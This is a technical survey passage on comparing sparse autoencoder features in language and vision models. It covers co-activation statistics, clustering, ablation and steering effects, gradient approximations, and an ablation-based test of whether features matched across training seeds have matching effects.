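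Comparing the text around features' firings can reveal related features that never fire together. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) turns each feature into a graph of the tokens that often appear near its strong activations, then compares the graphs. On 2,048 GPT-2 features, this produced groups dominated by alphabetic tokens, which clustering by decoder cosine did not. Counting each feature's most frequent nearby tokens gave purer groups overall (0.854, against 0.760 for the graphs), though the comparison slightly favors counting because the labels used to score purity also came from those tokens. Counting still seems a sensible place to start because it is simpler.

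Features that share only a topic can also look more closely related than they are. Suppose 1% of documents are about biology, and two features fire independently, each on a random 5% of the tokens in those documents and nowhere else. Over the whole corpus, they fire on the same token 100 times as often as their overall rates predict. Phi is only 0.05 at the token level, but close to 1 if the window is a document of several hundred tokens.

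Neuroscientists face a version of this problem, because two neurons can fire together when one drives the other or when both respond to the same stimulus. A common check is to pair one neuron's response on one trial with the other's response on a different trial. *Lateral Propagation from Sensory Cortex Provides Differential Gain for Sensory Selection* does this 100 times for each pair of neurons, keeping the timing of spikes within each trial. Synchrony that remains after this shuffling can come from the timing of the stimulus alone. Any additional synchrony in the unshuffled data must come from something specific to the trial, although that could still be an input both neurons receive.

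Two features in the same dictionary can hardly influence each other directly, because both are computed from the same activation vector and neither feeds into the other. Their co-activation comes from what they both respond to. Only a feature in an earlier layer can drive one in a later layer. To distinguish a shared topic from closer agreement, a researcher can shuffle one feature's activations among the tokens of each document. This preserves how often the feature fires in each document but breaks its token-by-token alignment with the other feature. If the co-activation hardly drops, a shared topic is enough to explain it.

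Features in a dictionary affect each other only through a cap on how many can fire. If a TopK rule allows two features per token, and three would respond at 3, 2.9 and 2.8, the third doesn't fire even though its response is nearly as strong. On average the effect is tiny. If exactly k of m equally frequent features fire on every token, the average phi between them is −1/(m − 1), which is −0.016 for 64 features and negligible for thousands. But the competition is concentrated among features that respond to the same tokens, which are the ones researchers are likely to compare.

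Other training methods can have larger effects. The study of concept hierarchies tried to build a co-activation graph for several kinds of dictionary. It couldn't build one for MP-SAE, which picks features one at a time, because the features fired together too rarely. The missing links reflect the training method at least as much as the image model.

Finally, rare features fire together too seldom to give useful counts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* points out that N examples with at most k active features each allow at most Nk firings in total. With a million tokens, a cap of 64 and 131,072 features, each feature fires at most 488 times on average. Two unrelated features that each fire 488 times would be expected to fire together on only 0.24 tokens, so a count of zero can't show whether they avoid each other or are unrelated.

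The usual response is to drop rare features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) recorded a dictionary of 384 features on 106,360 driving scenes and excluded the 125 that fired in fewer than 0.5% of scenes, along with one that fired in more than half. The remaining correlations are more reliable, but about a third of the dictionary has no score. Another option is to keep the rare features and test whether pairs that include them fire together more often than expected by chance. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* provides exact and approximate methods for this test.

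Tokens within a document aren't independent, so an error estimate should resample whole documents, as Suvorikova and colleagues do. But in one of their simulations, where a few rare documents had a large influence on the result, the 95% confidence intervals from this method contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

### Clusters and graphs of features

Researchers have mostly used these statistics to group features within a dictionary. In an early example, Li, Michaud and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features fired in the same 256-token blocks. They grouped the features by co-activation alone, without using their directions. With two groups, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and another for long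 scientific papers.

Li, Michaud and colleagues called these groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain, because features in the same group also tended to point in similar directions. They found the code and mathematics lobe with all five statistics they tried (Jaccard, Dice, overlap, simple matching and phi). Phi gave the closest match between co-activation and direction, 954 standard deviations above what shuffled labels produced. With 16,000 features, though, even a modest link would be many standard deviations from chance, so this figure shows that the link is real but not how strong it is.

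Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used much smaller groups to try to predict what a language model would learn from a set of preferred and rejected responses. Single features were too narrow for this, because a large dictionary may split one behaviour among many of them. The team recorded whether each of about 65,000 features fired anywhere in each text sample, computed the normalised mutual information of every pair, and linked the top 1% of pairs. They then used an algorithm to find densely linked communities and discarded those with fewer than four features, which left 814 clusters.

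For each cluster, Bhalla and colleagues measured how much more its features fired on preferred responses than on rejected ones. These differences predicted how the cluster's activity changed after training on the data, with an R² of 0.9, so the clusters are useful for describing what a model learns from a dataset. The result doesn't show that features in a cluster are interchangeable, because firing was compared over whole samples and two features could enter the same cluster by sharing a topic.

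Winnicki and colleagues built graphs of features from a biology textbook. They first removed features for punctuation, formatting and other generic patterns, which would otherwise have been linked to everything. They did this partly by comparing activity on the biology book with activity on history and geology textbooks. They then marked a feature as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there passed its threshold, and as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it was present in any sentence there. Finally, they used Jaccard scores to decide which features to link.

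The resulting graphs follow the book's organisation, with features for inheritance in one region and features for the respiratory system in another. The match was best for sentence and paragraph windows. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Winnicki and colleagues acknowledge, the filter had already favoured features that were active mainly in particular chapters or subchapters.

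A much smaller sample can work if another test follows. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used single prompts, such as a few sentences about capital cities. They linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens, and dropped features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text. A high correlation on such a short text means little by itself, because two features that fire only on the same single token have a correlation of exactly 1 whatever they represent.

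Deng and colleagues therefore ablated each group and kept those that changed the model's output. When they suppressed the group for China and amplified the one for Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's capital with "Abuja". Such swaps succeeded 96% of the time between countries but only 48% of the time between verbs.

The clusters depend on the rule for grouping features as well as on the statistic. The self-driving study links features with a correlation above 0.35 and treats every connected set of three or more as a cluster. If A correlates with B at 0.35 and B with C at 0.35, A and C end up in the same cluster even though their correlation could be as low as −0.76. If both correlations were 0.9, A and C would have to correlate at 0.62 or more. The study repeats its clustering at several thresholds, which is a reasonable precaution.

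### The same dictionaries on another topic

Co-activation can change with the subject of the text, unlike a decoder cosine. To measure this change, Suvorikova and colleagues evaluated the five small dictionaries described earlier on 768 passages about animals and 768 about families. For each pair of dictionaries, they matched features by activation similarity, allowing one feature to have several partners and giving more weight to features with more energy. The average similarity was 0.486 on the animal passages and 0.473 on the family passages.

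The gap of 0.013 is small, but it appeared in all ten pairs of dictionaries, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.011 to 0.015. About 64% of the gap arose because the change of topic shifted energy towards features with poorer matches, and the other 36% came from changes in the similarity scores themselves. When Suvorikova and colleagues gave no weight to topic words such as "mom" and "dog", 78% of the gap remained, so those words were not the main cause. When they weighted all features equally, they found no clear difference between the topics.

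The result didn't clearly hold in larger models. With ten seeds and 3,072 features per dictionary, the confidence interval for the difference included zero in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M. This doesn't rule out an effect of topic. In an analysis of GPT-2 with five seeds, similarity scores were lower on the family passages, but the energy shifted towards features with better matches, and the two changes partly cancelled. A study that reports only an average over mixed text would miss both changes.

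## Comparing what features do to the output

Two features can fire on the same tokens and still change the model's output in different ways. To find out whether they do, a researcher has to change one feature at a time and record what happens to the output. This involves five choices:

1. an intervention, such as ablating the feature or adding more of its decoder direction;
2. a baseline, which is the run of the network that serves as the comparison;
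3. a readout, such as the logits, the final layer's activation vector or another dictionary's features;
4. the inputs, including the tokens at which to intervene;
5. a formula for comparing the two features' effects.

The causal similarity defined earlier ablates each feature from the original activation vector, usually reads out the logits, and takes a cosine. Other reasonable choices can give a different score for the same two features.

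### The intervention and its size

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) write the common interventions as different edits along the same decoder direction. Zero ablation subtracts the feature's whole contribution. Mean ablation sets the activation to a fixed reference value, such as its average. Steering adds a fixed amount of the direction, whether or not the feature fires. Suppose the France feature has an average activation of 0.5. On "Paris", where it fires at 2, zero ablation subtracts 2 units of its direction and mean ablation subtracts 1.5. On "Tokyo", where it doesn't fire, zero ablation changes nothing, but mean ablation adds 0.5 units.

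*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts such interventions on a single scale. It pairs each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts. A dose of 1 leaves a unit at its normal value, −1 gives it the value it has on the partner statement, and 0 puts it halfway between. Suppose a unit has the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, and averages 2.5 over the whole dataset. Mean ablation is then a dose of 0.5, while zero ablation is a dose of −2, well outside the pair's natural range of −1 to 1. The same two procedures could give another unit quite different doses.

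The size of a perturbation matters because the output doesn't always change in proportion to it. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), short perturbations barely changed the output, and the change grew roughly linearly only beyond a certain length. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports that steering with a feature about coffee and health worked at a strength of 5, had unexpected results at 6 and broke the model's output at 8. Ablation doesn't require choosing a strength, but the feature's activation then determines the size of the change. Repeating a comparison with only half of each feature's contribution removed is an easy way to check whether the similarity score depends on that size.

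### Separating removal from reconstruction error

Replacing the activation vector with a reconstruction that leaves out one feature removes that feature but also introduces reconstruction error. In the earlier "Paris" example, the reconstruction without the France feature is (3.1, 0.4, 1.0), which differs from the original activation vector by (−1.3, −1.6, 0.1). Removing the feature accounts for only (−1.2, −1.6, 0) of this difference. The rest is reconstruction error, which is the same whichever feature the researcher ablates.

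This shared error makes unrelated features look alike. Suppose two features have effects of size 1 at right angles to each other, and the error adds a change of size r at right angles to both. The cosine between the two measured changes is r²/(1 + r²), which is 0.5 when r is 1 and 0.9 when r is 3. Even a small error in the activation vector can have a large effect on the output. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found only a weak correlation between the size of a random perturbation and its effect on a language model's loss.

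Two methods avoid counting the reconstruction error as part of the feature's effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares the reconstruction without the feature to the reconstruction with it. Guo and colleagues subtract the feature's contribution from the original activation vector, which keeps the error in both runs. Both methods remove the same contribution, but the later layers receive different activations and may respond differently. The second method seems better for comparing two dictionaries, because both ablations start from the same activation vector. In the first, each ablation starts from its own dictionary's reconstruction.

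If the error contains part of the concept, ablating the feature while keeping the error leaves that part behind. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, test for this by replacing each activation vector with the average vector plus the error. If the model performs better than with the average alone, the error contains information about the task that no feature ablation can remove.

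### What to read out, and where

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but changes the cosine between two effects. Suppose that, in a vocabulary of two tokens, one ablation raises the logits by 5 and 4, and another by 4 and 5. The cosine between these effects is 0.98, although the first ablation makes the first token more likely and the second makes it less likely. If we subtract each effect's average, the cosine becomes −1.

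Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use an inner product that also accounts for how likely each token is:

⟨e, e′⟩ = Σₜ pₜ (eₜ − ē)(e′ₜ − ē′)

Here pₜ is the probability of token t before the intervention, and ē is the average of e weighted by those probabilities. A plain cosine weights every token in the vocabulary equally, including tens of thousands that the model would almost never produce.

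A researcher studying a particular task can use a single number, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Makelov and colleagues prefer this difference to accuracy because it registers changes too small to alter the answer. But a single number can only go up or down, so if the later layers' sensitivity were the same on every input, causal similarity with this readout would just be activation similarity with a plus or minus sign.

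The final layer's activation vector is a compact alternative to the logits. Hoang and colleagues store the change in this vector, which has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B. They then use the model's output matrix to recover the inner products of the logit changes exactly. They leave out the last step, which squashes the logits into a fixed range. In their checks, that step altered some logit changes by up to 1.44.

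Comparing features by their effects on an earlier layer instead of the output can lead to a different conclusion. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation vector. Inserting their reconstructions gave similar outputs but quite different activations in the layers between. Two features could likewise have similar effects on the logits but different effects on the layers before them. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) records both the logits and the activations of a fixed set of features in a later layer, to catch side effects that don't show up in the next token.

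A feature's measured effect also depends on where in the image it is suppressed. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing a feature only where it fired most strongly lowered the correct class's logit by an average of 0.007, compared with 0.098 when it was suppressed everywhere.

A cosine is a sensible way to compare the resulting effects if only their direction matters. Someone who wants to replace one ablation with another also needs the size to match, which the relative squared difference measures:

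E[‖eⱼ − eₖ‖²] / E[‖eⱼ‖²]

This measure is 0 if the effects are identical and 1 if feature k does nothing. It is also 1 if feature k always has twice the effect of feature j, even though the cosine between their effects is then 1.

### What a gradient saves and loses

Exact ablation needs a separate run of the later layers for every feature on every input where it fires. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) avoids this with attribution patching, which estimates effects from a gradient. The gradient g is the rate at which a chosen output number changes with each entry of the activation vector. The estimated effect of ablating feature j is −hⱼ (dⱼ · g). If g is (0.5, 1, 0) on "Paris", the estimates are −1.5 for the city names feature, −2.2 for the France feature and −0.6 for the capitalised words feature. One backward pass computes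 g, and each feature then needs only a dot product.

The saving is this large only if the readout is a single number. To measure effects on the whole vocabulary, a researcher would need a backward pass for every token's logit or a separate derivative calculation for every feature, each taking about as much compute as an ablation. A compromise is to run backward passes from a few dozen random weighted sums of the logits. If the weights are independent with mean zero and variance one, the average product of two features' effects on these sums estimates the inner product of their effects on all the logits.

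The estimates are rough for large changes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with exact interventions on the connections between a language model's components and found an R² of only 0.27. The estimates were about twice as large as the real effects, in the case it examined closely because the response leveled off partway through the change. Guo and colleagues had better results with single SAE features in four combinations of model and dictionary. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign 91% to 97% of the time. Predictions based on how the output varied with the feature's activation across prompts were right only 17% to 35% of the time. Their test supports using gradients to predict whether an ablation will raise or lower an output, but the correct sign gives little information about the size of the change.

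A gradient can also be zero where the real effect isn't. *SAGE* (2024) addresses this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the original and the changed activation. In the earlier example of a network with output z − 2z³, the gradient at the starting point gave the wrong sign for the effect. Averaging the gradient at ten evenly spaced points along the way gives an estimated rise of 0.995, close to the true rise of 1.

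*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out that integrated gradients must equal the mean-ablation effect, apart from the error of using a limited number of points, if they start from the average activation and move one component at a time while the others keep their normal values. This calculation takes more computation than the ablation it replaces. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a visual model built on the wiring of a fly's brain, adds that gradient methods rank the important connections well under several kinds of intervention, but the estimated sizes are meaningful only for the intervention that the calculation assumes. A researcher could therefore use gradients to choose candidate pairs and exact ablations to score them.

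### Same effect or same inputs

As its factorization showed, causal similarity is a single score that depends both on whether two features change the output in the same direction when each fires and on whether they fire on the same inputs.

A researcher can compare only the direction of two features' effects by averaging each feature's effect over the inputs where it fires and taking the cosine of the two averages. The two narrow "Monday" features have a causal similarity of zero, but they would score 1 on this measure if both had the same effect. A researcher can also steer, adding the same small amount of each decoder direction on the same inputs and comparing the changes for each input. Steering doesn't require either feature to fire, so the comparison doesn't depend on when they do. However, it can test a direction in contexts where the model never uses it.

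Averaging is simpler, but it assumes that a feature does roughly the same thing each time it fires. Hoang and colleagues tested this and found that it is rarely true.

### Effects that change with the context

Their experiment used three dictionaries of about 65,000 features each for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B: a plain SAE with a penalty on activation (labelled ReLU), a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together. For each feature, they took up to 64 inputs on which it fired, ablated the feature at one token and recorded the change in the logits. They then scaled every change to length one, leaving only its direction.

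The features came from five tasks. In four of them, the answer depends on the prompt: copying the word that followed an earlier random sequence, giving the label that the prompt assigns to certain words, completing a rule about invented categories, and translating a word after a few examples. Hoang and colleagues call features from these tasks "pointer-like", though translation also draws on vocabulary the model learned in training. To be selected, a feature had to fire on at least 90% of a task's examples and meet a similar test within groups of related prompts. This gave 239 selections across the three dictionaries, with some features selected for more than one task.

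These features matter to the tasks. Ablating the nine features that the TopK dictionary supplied for the labelling task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

The fifth task was naming the country a city is in, which depends on facts learned in training. An automated search chose "value-like" features, which could change the model's answer from one country to another. Of these, 10,632 had measurable effects on at least eight inputs. A feature counted as having one direction if the average cosine between its effects on different inputs was at least 0.8 and it passed some further checks.

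| Features | Number | One direction | A few directions | Diffuse | No pattern assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt operations, all dictionaries | 239 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 31.0% | 66.5% |
| countries, ReLU | 7,715 | 0.06% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 61.7% |
| countries, TopK | 1,167 | 1.2% | 36.3% | 23.7% | 37.8% |
| countries, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 0.3% | 30.3% | 25.8% | 43.4% |

Only 25 of the 10,632 country features had effects along a single direction. Many more had effects confined to a few directions, which was very rare among the features for operations on the prompt. Hoang and colleagues attribute this difference to what the features do. A feature that helps with copying should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another, so its effect has to change with the word, while a feature for France acts on a more stable set of related words.

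That explanation is plausible, but the selection rules favour it. A feature qualified for the copying task if it fired on nearly every example, and the correct answers varied widely. The country search kept about a fifth of the ReLU dictionary (12,900 features), and some of these probably have little to do with countries.

The share of features counted as having one direction also depends on the threshold, since a feature with an average cosine of 0.6 would fall below it but still have a strong common tendency. Because the measure weights all logits equally, scattered changes among very unlikely tokens can lower the measured agreement. The inner product used by Gong and colleagues might give higher figures. The experiment covers one layer of one model, so the percentages may not hold for other layers or models.

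Even so, average effects need a check before anyone compares them. If n effects of length one have an average pairwise cosine of C, the length of their average is

√(C + (1 − C)/n)

The length of the overall average is also the average cosine between a single effect and that average. With 64 inputs, it is 0.90 when C is 0.8, but only 0.34 when C is 0.1. Unrelated effects would give 0.125. A short average therefore describes hardly any of the individual effects.

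A feature's average effect can be misleading. If two dictionaries contain identical copying features, but a researcher measures one on prompts about fruit and the other on prompts about vehicles, the average effects would have a cosine near zero, even though causal similarity on a shared set of prompts would be 1. A feature can also push the output along one axis but in opposite directions in different contexts, so that its average effect is close to zero. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* scores agreement separately with and without regard to sign, which distinguishes this case from effects with no common axis.

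### Finding absorption through shared effects

Average effects can reveal a relation that activation similarity misses. When a "short" feature absorbs part of a "starts with S" feature, the two never fire on the same token, but ablating either one removes information about the first letter. Researchers can therefore search for absorption by looking for pairs of features that have similar average effects but never fire together.

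The earlier two-dimensional example illustrates this if the readout is a second dictionary without absorption. Ablating the absorbing "short" feature on the word "short" lowers both of the second dictionary's features by 1, so the effect is (−1, −1). Ablating the S feature on "sun" lowers only the second dictionary's S feature, so the effect is (−1, 0). The cosine between these effects is 0.71, while the activation similarity is 0. The decoder cosine is also 0.71 here, so the decoder directions alone would be reason to suspect that the features are related. The effects also show that both features influence the first letter, and in a real network they show whether later layers respond to it.

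The method fails if the second dictionary has the same absorption. Its S feature then does not activate on "short" before or after the ablation, so the effects are on different features and their cosine is 0. A dictionary trained with a different seed may avoid this, because absorption can differ between seeds.

The method has worked poorly in practice, and a high score is at most a reason to inspect a pair by hand. An exploratory test on Gemma-2-2B measured effects on the features of a later layer's dictionary. The cosines didn't form two groups, as they should have if the score separated absorption from everything else, and pairs that looked like absorption turned up at both ends of the range. Some high-scoring pairs seemed unrelated. Others could fire together on a suitable prompt, but the sample of about a million prompts had missed it. Single-token features were also a problem, because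 a "Barack" feature and an "Obama" feature never fire together but can have similar effects. An ordinary split, such as the one between the "Monday" features, would look the same.

### Backups, interactions and tiny effects

Ablating a feature can have almost no effect on an output that depends on it. Suppose two features each fire at 1, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Ablating either one leaves the output at 1, while ablating both lowers it to 0. Each feature's individual effect is zero, so their causal similarity is undefined, even though they contribute to the sum in the same way.

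Gong and colleagues describe a real case in GPT-2 small. When the model completes a sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary, three attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) help it choose "Mary". Removing all three lowers the logit lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

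Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring how much each head's effect grows after the three main heads are removed. This measure ranked a backup above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Researchers could run the same test on features that seem to do nothing.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components already oppose the main signal in the normal model, rather than lying dormant as backups, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. They studied 81 units downstream of the main signal in four language models, and the contributions of 68 changed roughly linearly with the dose. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. On either account, the measured effect of an ablation includes the response of other components, so two features can have similar direct effects but different total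 effects.

Other active features can alter an effect in the same way. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed the 16 most active features on each prompt in hundreds of combinations and measured how much of the variation in the output a sum of separate effects could explain. The sum left some variation unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but often not much. For subject-verb agreement in the Mistral-7B model, the unexplained share was about 2%, compared with 12% when they replaced the features with random rotations of them. Removing only half of each feature's contribution reduced the unexplained share in eight of nine settings. Single effects therefore seem a reasonable first approximation when few features change at once, although these tests covered only the most active features at one token.

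Many single features also have effects too small to compare. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) ablated 300 features chosen for their activity and their correlation with correct answers, and found negligible changes in the model's accuracy and in how well its confidence matched that accuracy. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that ablating one feature rarely changed a behaviour already known to involve it. The study suggests this is because other features carry the same information and the model can recover it from other tokens.

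The cosine between two features' effects may be high even when both effects are mostly rounding error, if the same error enters both. One safeguard is to subtract random directions of the same length as each feature's contribution and keep only features whose effects are clearly larger than those of the random directions. Features that fail this test have no causal score, so any average over the rest should be reported with the number excluded.

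## Testing whether matched directions have matched effects

Features from two dictionaries that are matched by decoder cosine may have different effects when ablated. In November 2026, Li tested this in two image models by ablating a feature and its match and comparing the results.

### The output test

The two models, each with twelve layers, were DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP, trained on images paired with text. Li used three settings: layer 6 of DINOv2 and layer 11 of SigLIP, both with 6,144 features per dictionary, and layer 11 of DINOv2 with 3,072. In each setting, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on the same tokens and sampled 128 features from each. Li then paired each sampled feature with one feature in each of the other four dictionaries, using the one-to-one matching that maximised total decoder cosine. This gave 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per setting.

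Li ablated each feature on every token of an image and, separately, ablated its match in the same way. The output error, ε, is the relative squared difference between the two effects. Li computed it from all the model's final vectors on 500 images that were not used to train the SAEs or to set any prediction. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the effects is at most half as long as the first effect. If both effects point in exactly the same direction, the pair passes when the second is between 0.5 and 1.5 times as long as the first. The order of the pair can therefore matter, because a match with half the feature's effect just passes, but the same two features fail if swapped.

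Expanding the square gives ε = 1 + R² − 2RS, where S is the causal similarity defined earlier and R is the size of the matched effect divided by the size of the first. For a given S, the error is smallest when R = S, where it equals 1 − S². A pair with a causal similarity below about 0.87 therefore fails whatever the sizes of the effects.

Ablation, unlike steering, also didn't require Li to choose a sign, and a wrong sign can ruin a test. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a steering test that assumed every matched feature pointed the same way as its concept. One feature pointed the opposite way, so steering pushed the toy network's output into a range that its last step sets to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0.

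### How many pairs passed

The table counts a match as strong if its decoder cosine and its encoder cosine are both above 0.7.

| Setting | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Strong matches | Strong matches that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 208 (41%) |
| SigLIP layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 281 (21%) |
| DINOv2 layer 11, half width | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 226 (11%) |

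No weak match passed in any of the three settings. The usual threshold of 0.7 therefore excluded no usable pairs, but it accepted many whose ablations had different effects.

Li designed the test on a fourth setting, DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. Moving to layer 6 cut the share to 12%, halving the width raised it to 70%, and switching to SigLIP made almost no difference. It's hard to say whether depth and width themselves cause these changes, because far more features fire per token at DINOv2 layer 6 than at half width. The order of the three settings doesn't depend on the bound of 0.25. Raising the bound from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the share that passes from 7.5% to 16% at DINOv2 layer 6 and from 61% to 75% at half width.

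Almost no pairs passed in the controls. Li matched features into SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. With SAEs trained on random noise that had the same covariance as the real tokens, one pair in 5,120 passed. Li later added a third control that kept the trained dictionaries but gave each feature another feature's match. None of those 4,608 pairs passed, compared with 640 of the 1,536 correctly matched pairs for the same features.

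The zero for random directions is weaker evidence than it looks, because those pairs had almost no chance of passing. Both models have 768 dimensions, where the closest of 6,144 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.14. In a more informative preliminary check, Li copied each dictionary, kept every decoder direction and shuffled the encoder rows among the features. Each feature and its match then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 but fired on different inputs, and none of the 640 pairs in each setting passed.

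Some failures might be due to splitting, since a single match can't reproduce a feature that the other dictionary divides among several. To test this, Li replaced the match with a weighted sum of all the features in the second dictionary, with weights fitted to reproduce the first feature's contribution. This raised the number of passes only slightly, to 345, 1,104 and 1,852. Among the 3,814 weak matches, just 17 passed, so splitting doesn't explain the failure for nearly all of these features.

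### The error at the edited layer

A similar error can be computed from the two contributions alone, before any later layer runs. Let the first feature have activation h and direction d, and its match h′ and d′. Both directions have length one, so on a single token

‖h′d′ − hd‖² = h² + h′² − 2hh′(d · d′)

Let c be the decoder cosine, d · d′, and ρ the activation similarity. Let r be the size of the match's activations relative to the first feature's, √(Σh′² / Σh²). Summing over tokens and dividing by Σh² turns the second term into r². By the definition of ρ, Σhh′ / Σh² equals rρ. The result is

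layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

| Decoder cosine c | Activation similarity ρ | Size ratio r | Layer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.96 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With r = 1, a layer error of at most 0.25 requires cρ to be at least 0.875. A decoder cosine of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6 even if the two features fire identically. The best size ratio, r = cρ, only lowers the error to 1 − (cρ)², or 0.51 in this case. Because c and ρ multiply, the error can also exceed 0.25 when both are moderately high. If both are 0.93, the error is just above 0.25 even at the best size ratio.

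The 0.7 threshold may still be reasonable for finding a feature again after retraining, but it can't establish that one ablation can replace another.

### Predicting the outcome

Directions predict the outcome well if the thresholds are strict enough. Before measuring the three settings, Li fixed a rule that predicts a pass when the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. In the three settings, the rule was wrong for 57, 66 and 86 of the 2,560 pairs, or at most 3.4%. The formula for the layer error helps explain why such a high decoder threshold works. At c = 0.96 and r = 1, a pair needs an activation similarity of 0.91 to pass, and the encoder cosine gives some indication of whether the pair reaches it.

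The error rate at DINOv2 layer 6 is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that every pair would fail would be wrong only 12% of the time. The cosine rule wrongly predicted failure for 53 of the 304 passing pairs there. Most of its mistakes in the other settings were also missed passes, which do little harm because a researcher only loses a match that would have worked. Wrongly predicting a pass is worse, because the ablation then has a different effect in the second dictionary. The cosine rule did this for 4, 1 and 15 pairs in the three settings.

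After seeing the outcomes, Li added the layer rule, which predicts a pass when the layer error is at most 0.25. It was wrong for 34, 23 and 34 pairs, or at most 1.3%. Because the outcomes could have influenced this rule, Li fixed both rules and then tested them on different images and another 128 features sampled from each dictionary.

| Wrong predictions, of 2,560 pairs | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11, half width |
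|---|---|---|---|
| cosine rule, first features | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| layer rule, first features | 34 | 23 | 34 |
| cosine rule, second features | 58 | 63 | 63 |
| layer rule, second features | 33 | 32 | 38 |

The advantage held up. There is also little room to improve on the layer rule, because the output test gave different results on two halves of the original 500 images for 28, 41 and 46 pairs.

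Firing patterns seem to contain most of the information that the directions miss. On 500 new images, a rule based only on activation similarity was wrong for 41, 57 and 45 of the first pairs, compared with 65, 56 and 81 for the cosine rule. This suggests that, once two features point the same way, checking when they fire is more informative than requiring an even higher cosine. All of these pairs had already been matched by direction, so the result doesn't show that activation similarity alone would find good partners in a whole dictionary.

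Of the three comparisons Li planned in advance, only the one between matched pairs and controls succeeded in every setting. Li also tested whether the output test agrees with itself across image halves clearly more often than the cosine rule agrees with it. It did so in only one setting, by a margin of one pair, and in none on new images. Li couldn't determine whether features that pass keep their meaning across seeds, because the object labels supplied with the images left more than nine in ten features unnamed.

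The results also depend slightly on the choice of output. Between 13% and 69% of pairs passed when the output was the single vector that a classifier would take as input. With this output, the layer rule was wrong for up to 93 pairs (3.6%) and the cosine rule for up to 126.

At DINOv2 layer 6, after the run up to the edited layer, which both share, the output test took 1.081 seconds per pair and the layer rule took 0.010. To save time, one can accept the prediction when both rules agree and run the output test on the remaining pairs, of which there were only 37 to 68 per setting. Between 13 and 27 of the accepted predictions were still wrong.

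### A pair that agrees at the layer but not at the output

Li also looked for pairs whose layer error and output error consistently fell on opposite sides of 0.25. Eight of the 7,680 pairs did so, in the same direction, on both halves of two sets of images. All eight repeated this on a third set of 250 images, but only one had a margin large enough that resampling the images almost never reversed it.

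That pair comes from DINOv2 layer 11 at half width. On the third set, it passed comfortably at the layer, with an error of 0.178, but clearly failed at the output, with an error of 0.451. The match was about 1.08 times as large as the first feature at both points, so size doesn't explain the higher output error. The cosine similarity between the two changes, calculated from the error formula, fell from 0.92 at the layer to 0.79 at the output.

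Only the twelfth layer and a final normalisation come after the edit. The error had already reached 0.408 before the normalisation, so the twelfth layer produced most of it. That layer increased the difference between the two contributions, relative to the first feature's contribution, by a factor of about 1.5. This matches the earlier theoretical examples, where later layers respond strongly to the small part in which two directions differ. Leaving out the image with the largest difference still gives an error of 0.446, so a few odd images don't explain the result. Nobody knows what the feature represents, because it couldn't be named from the object labels.

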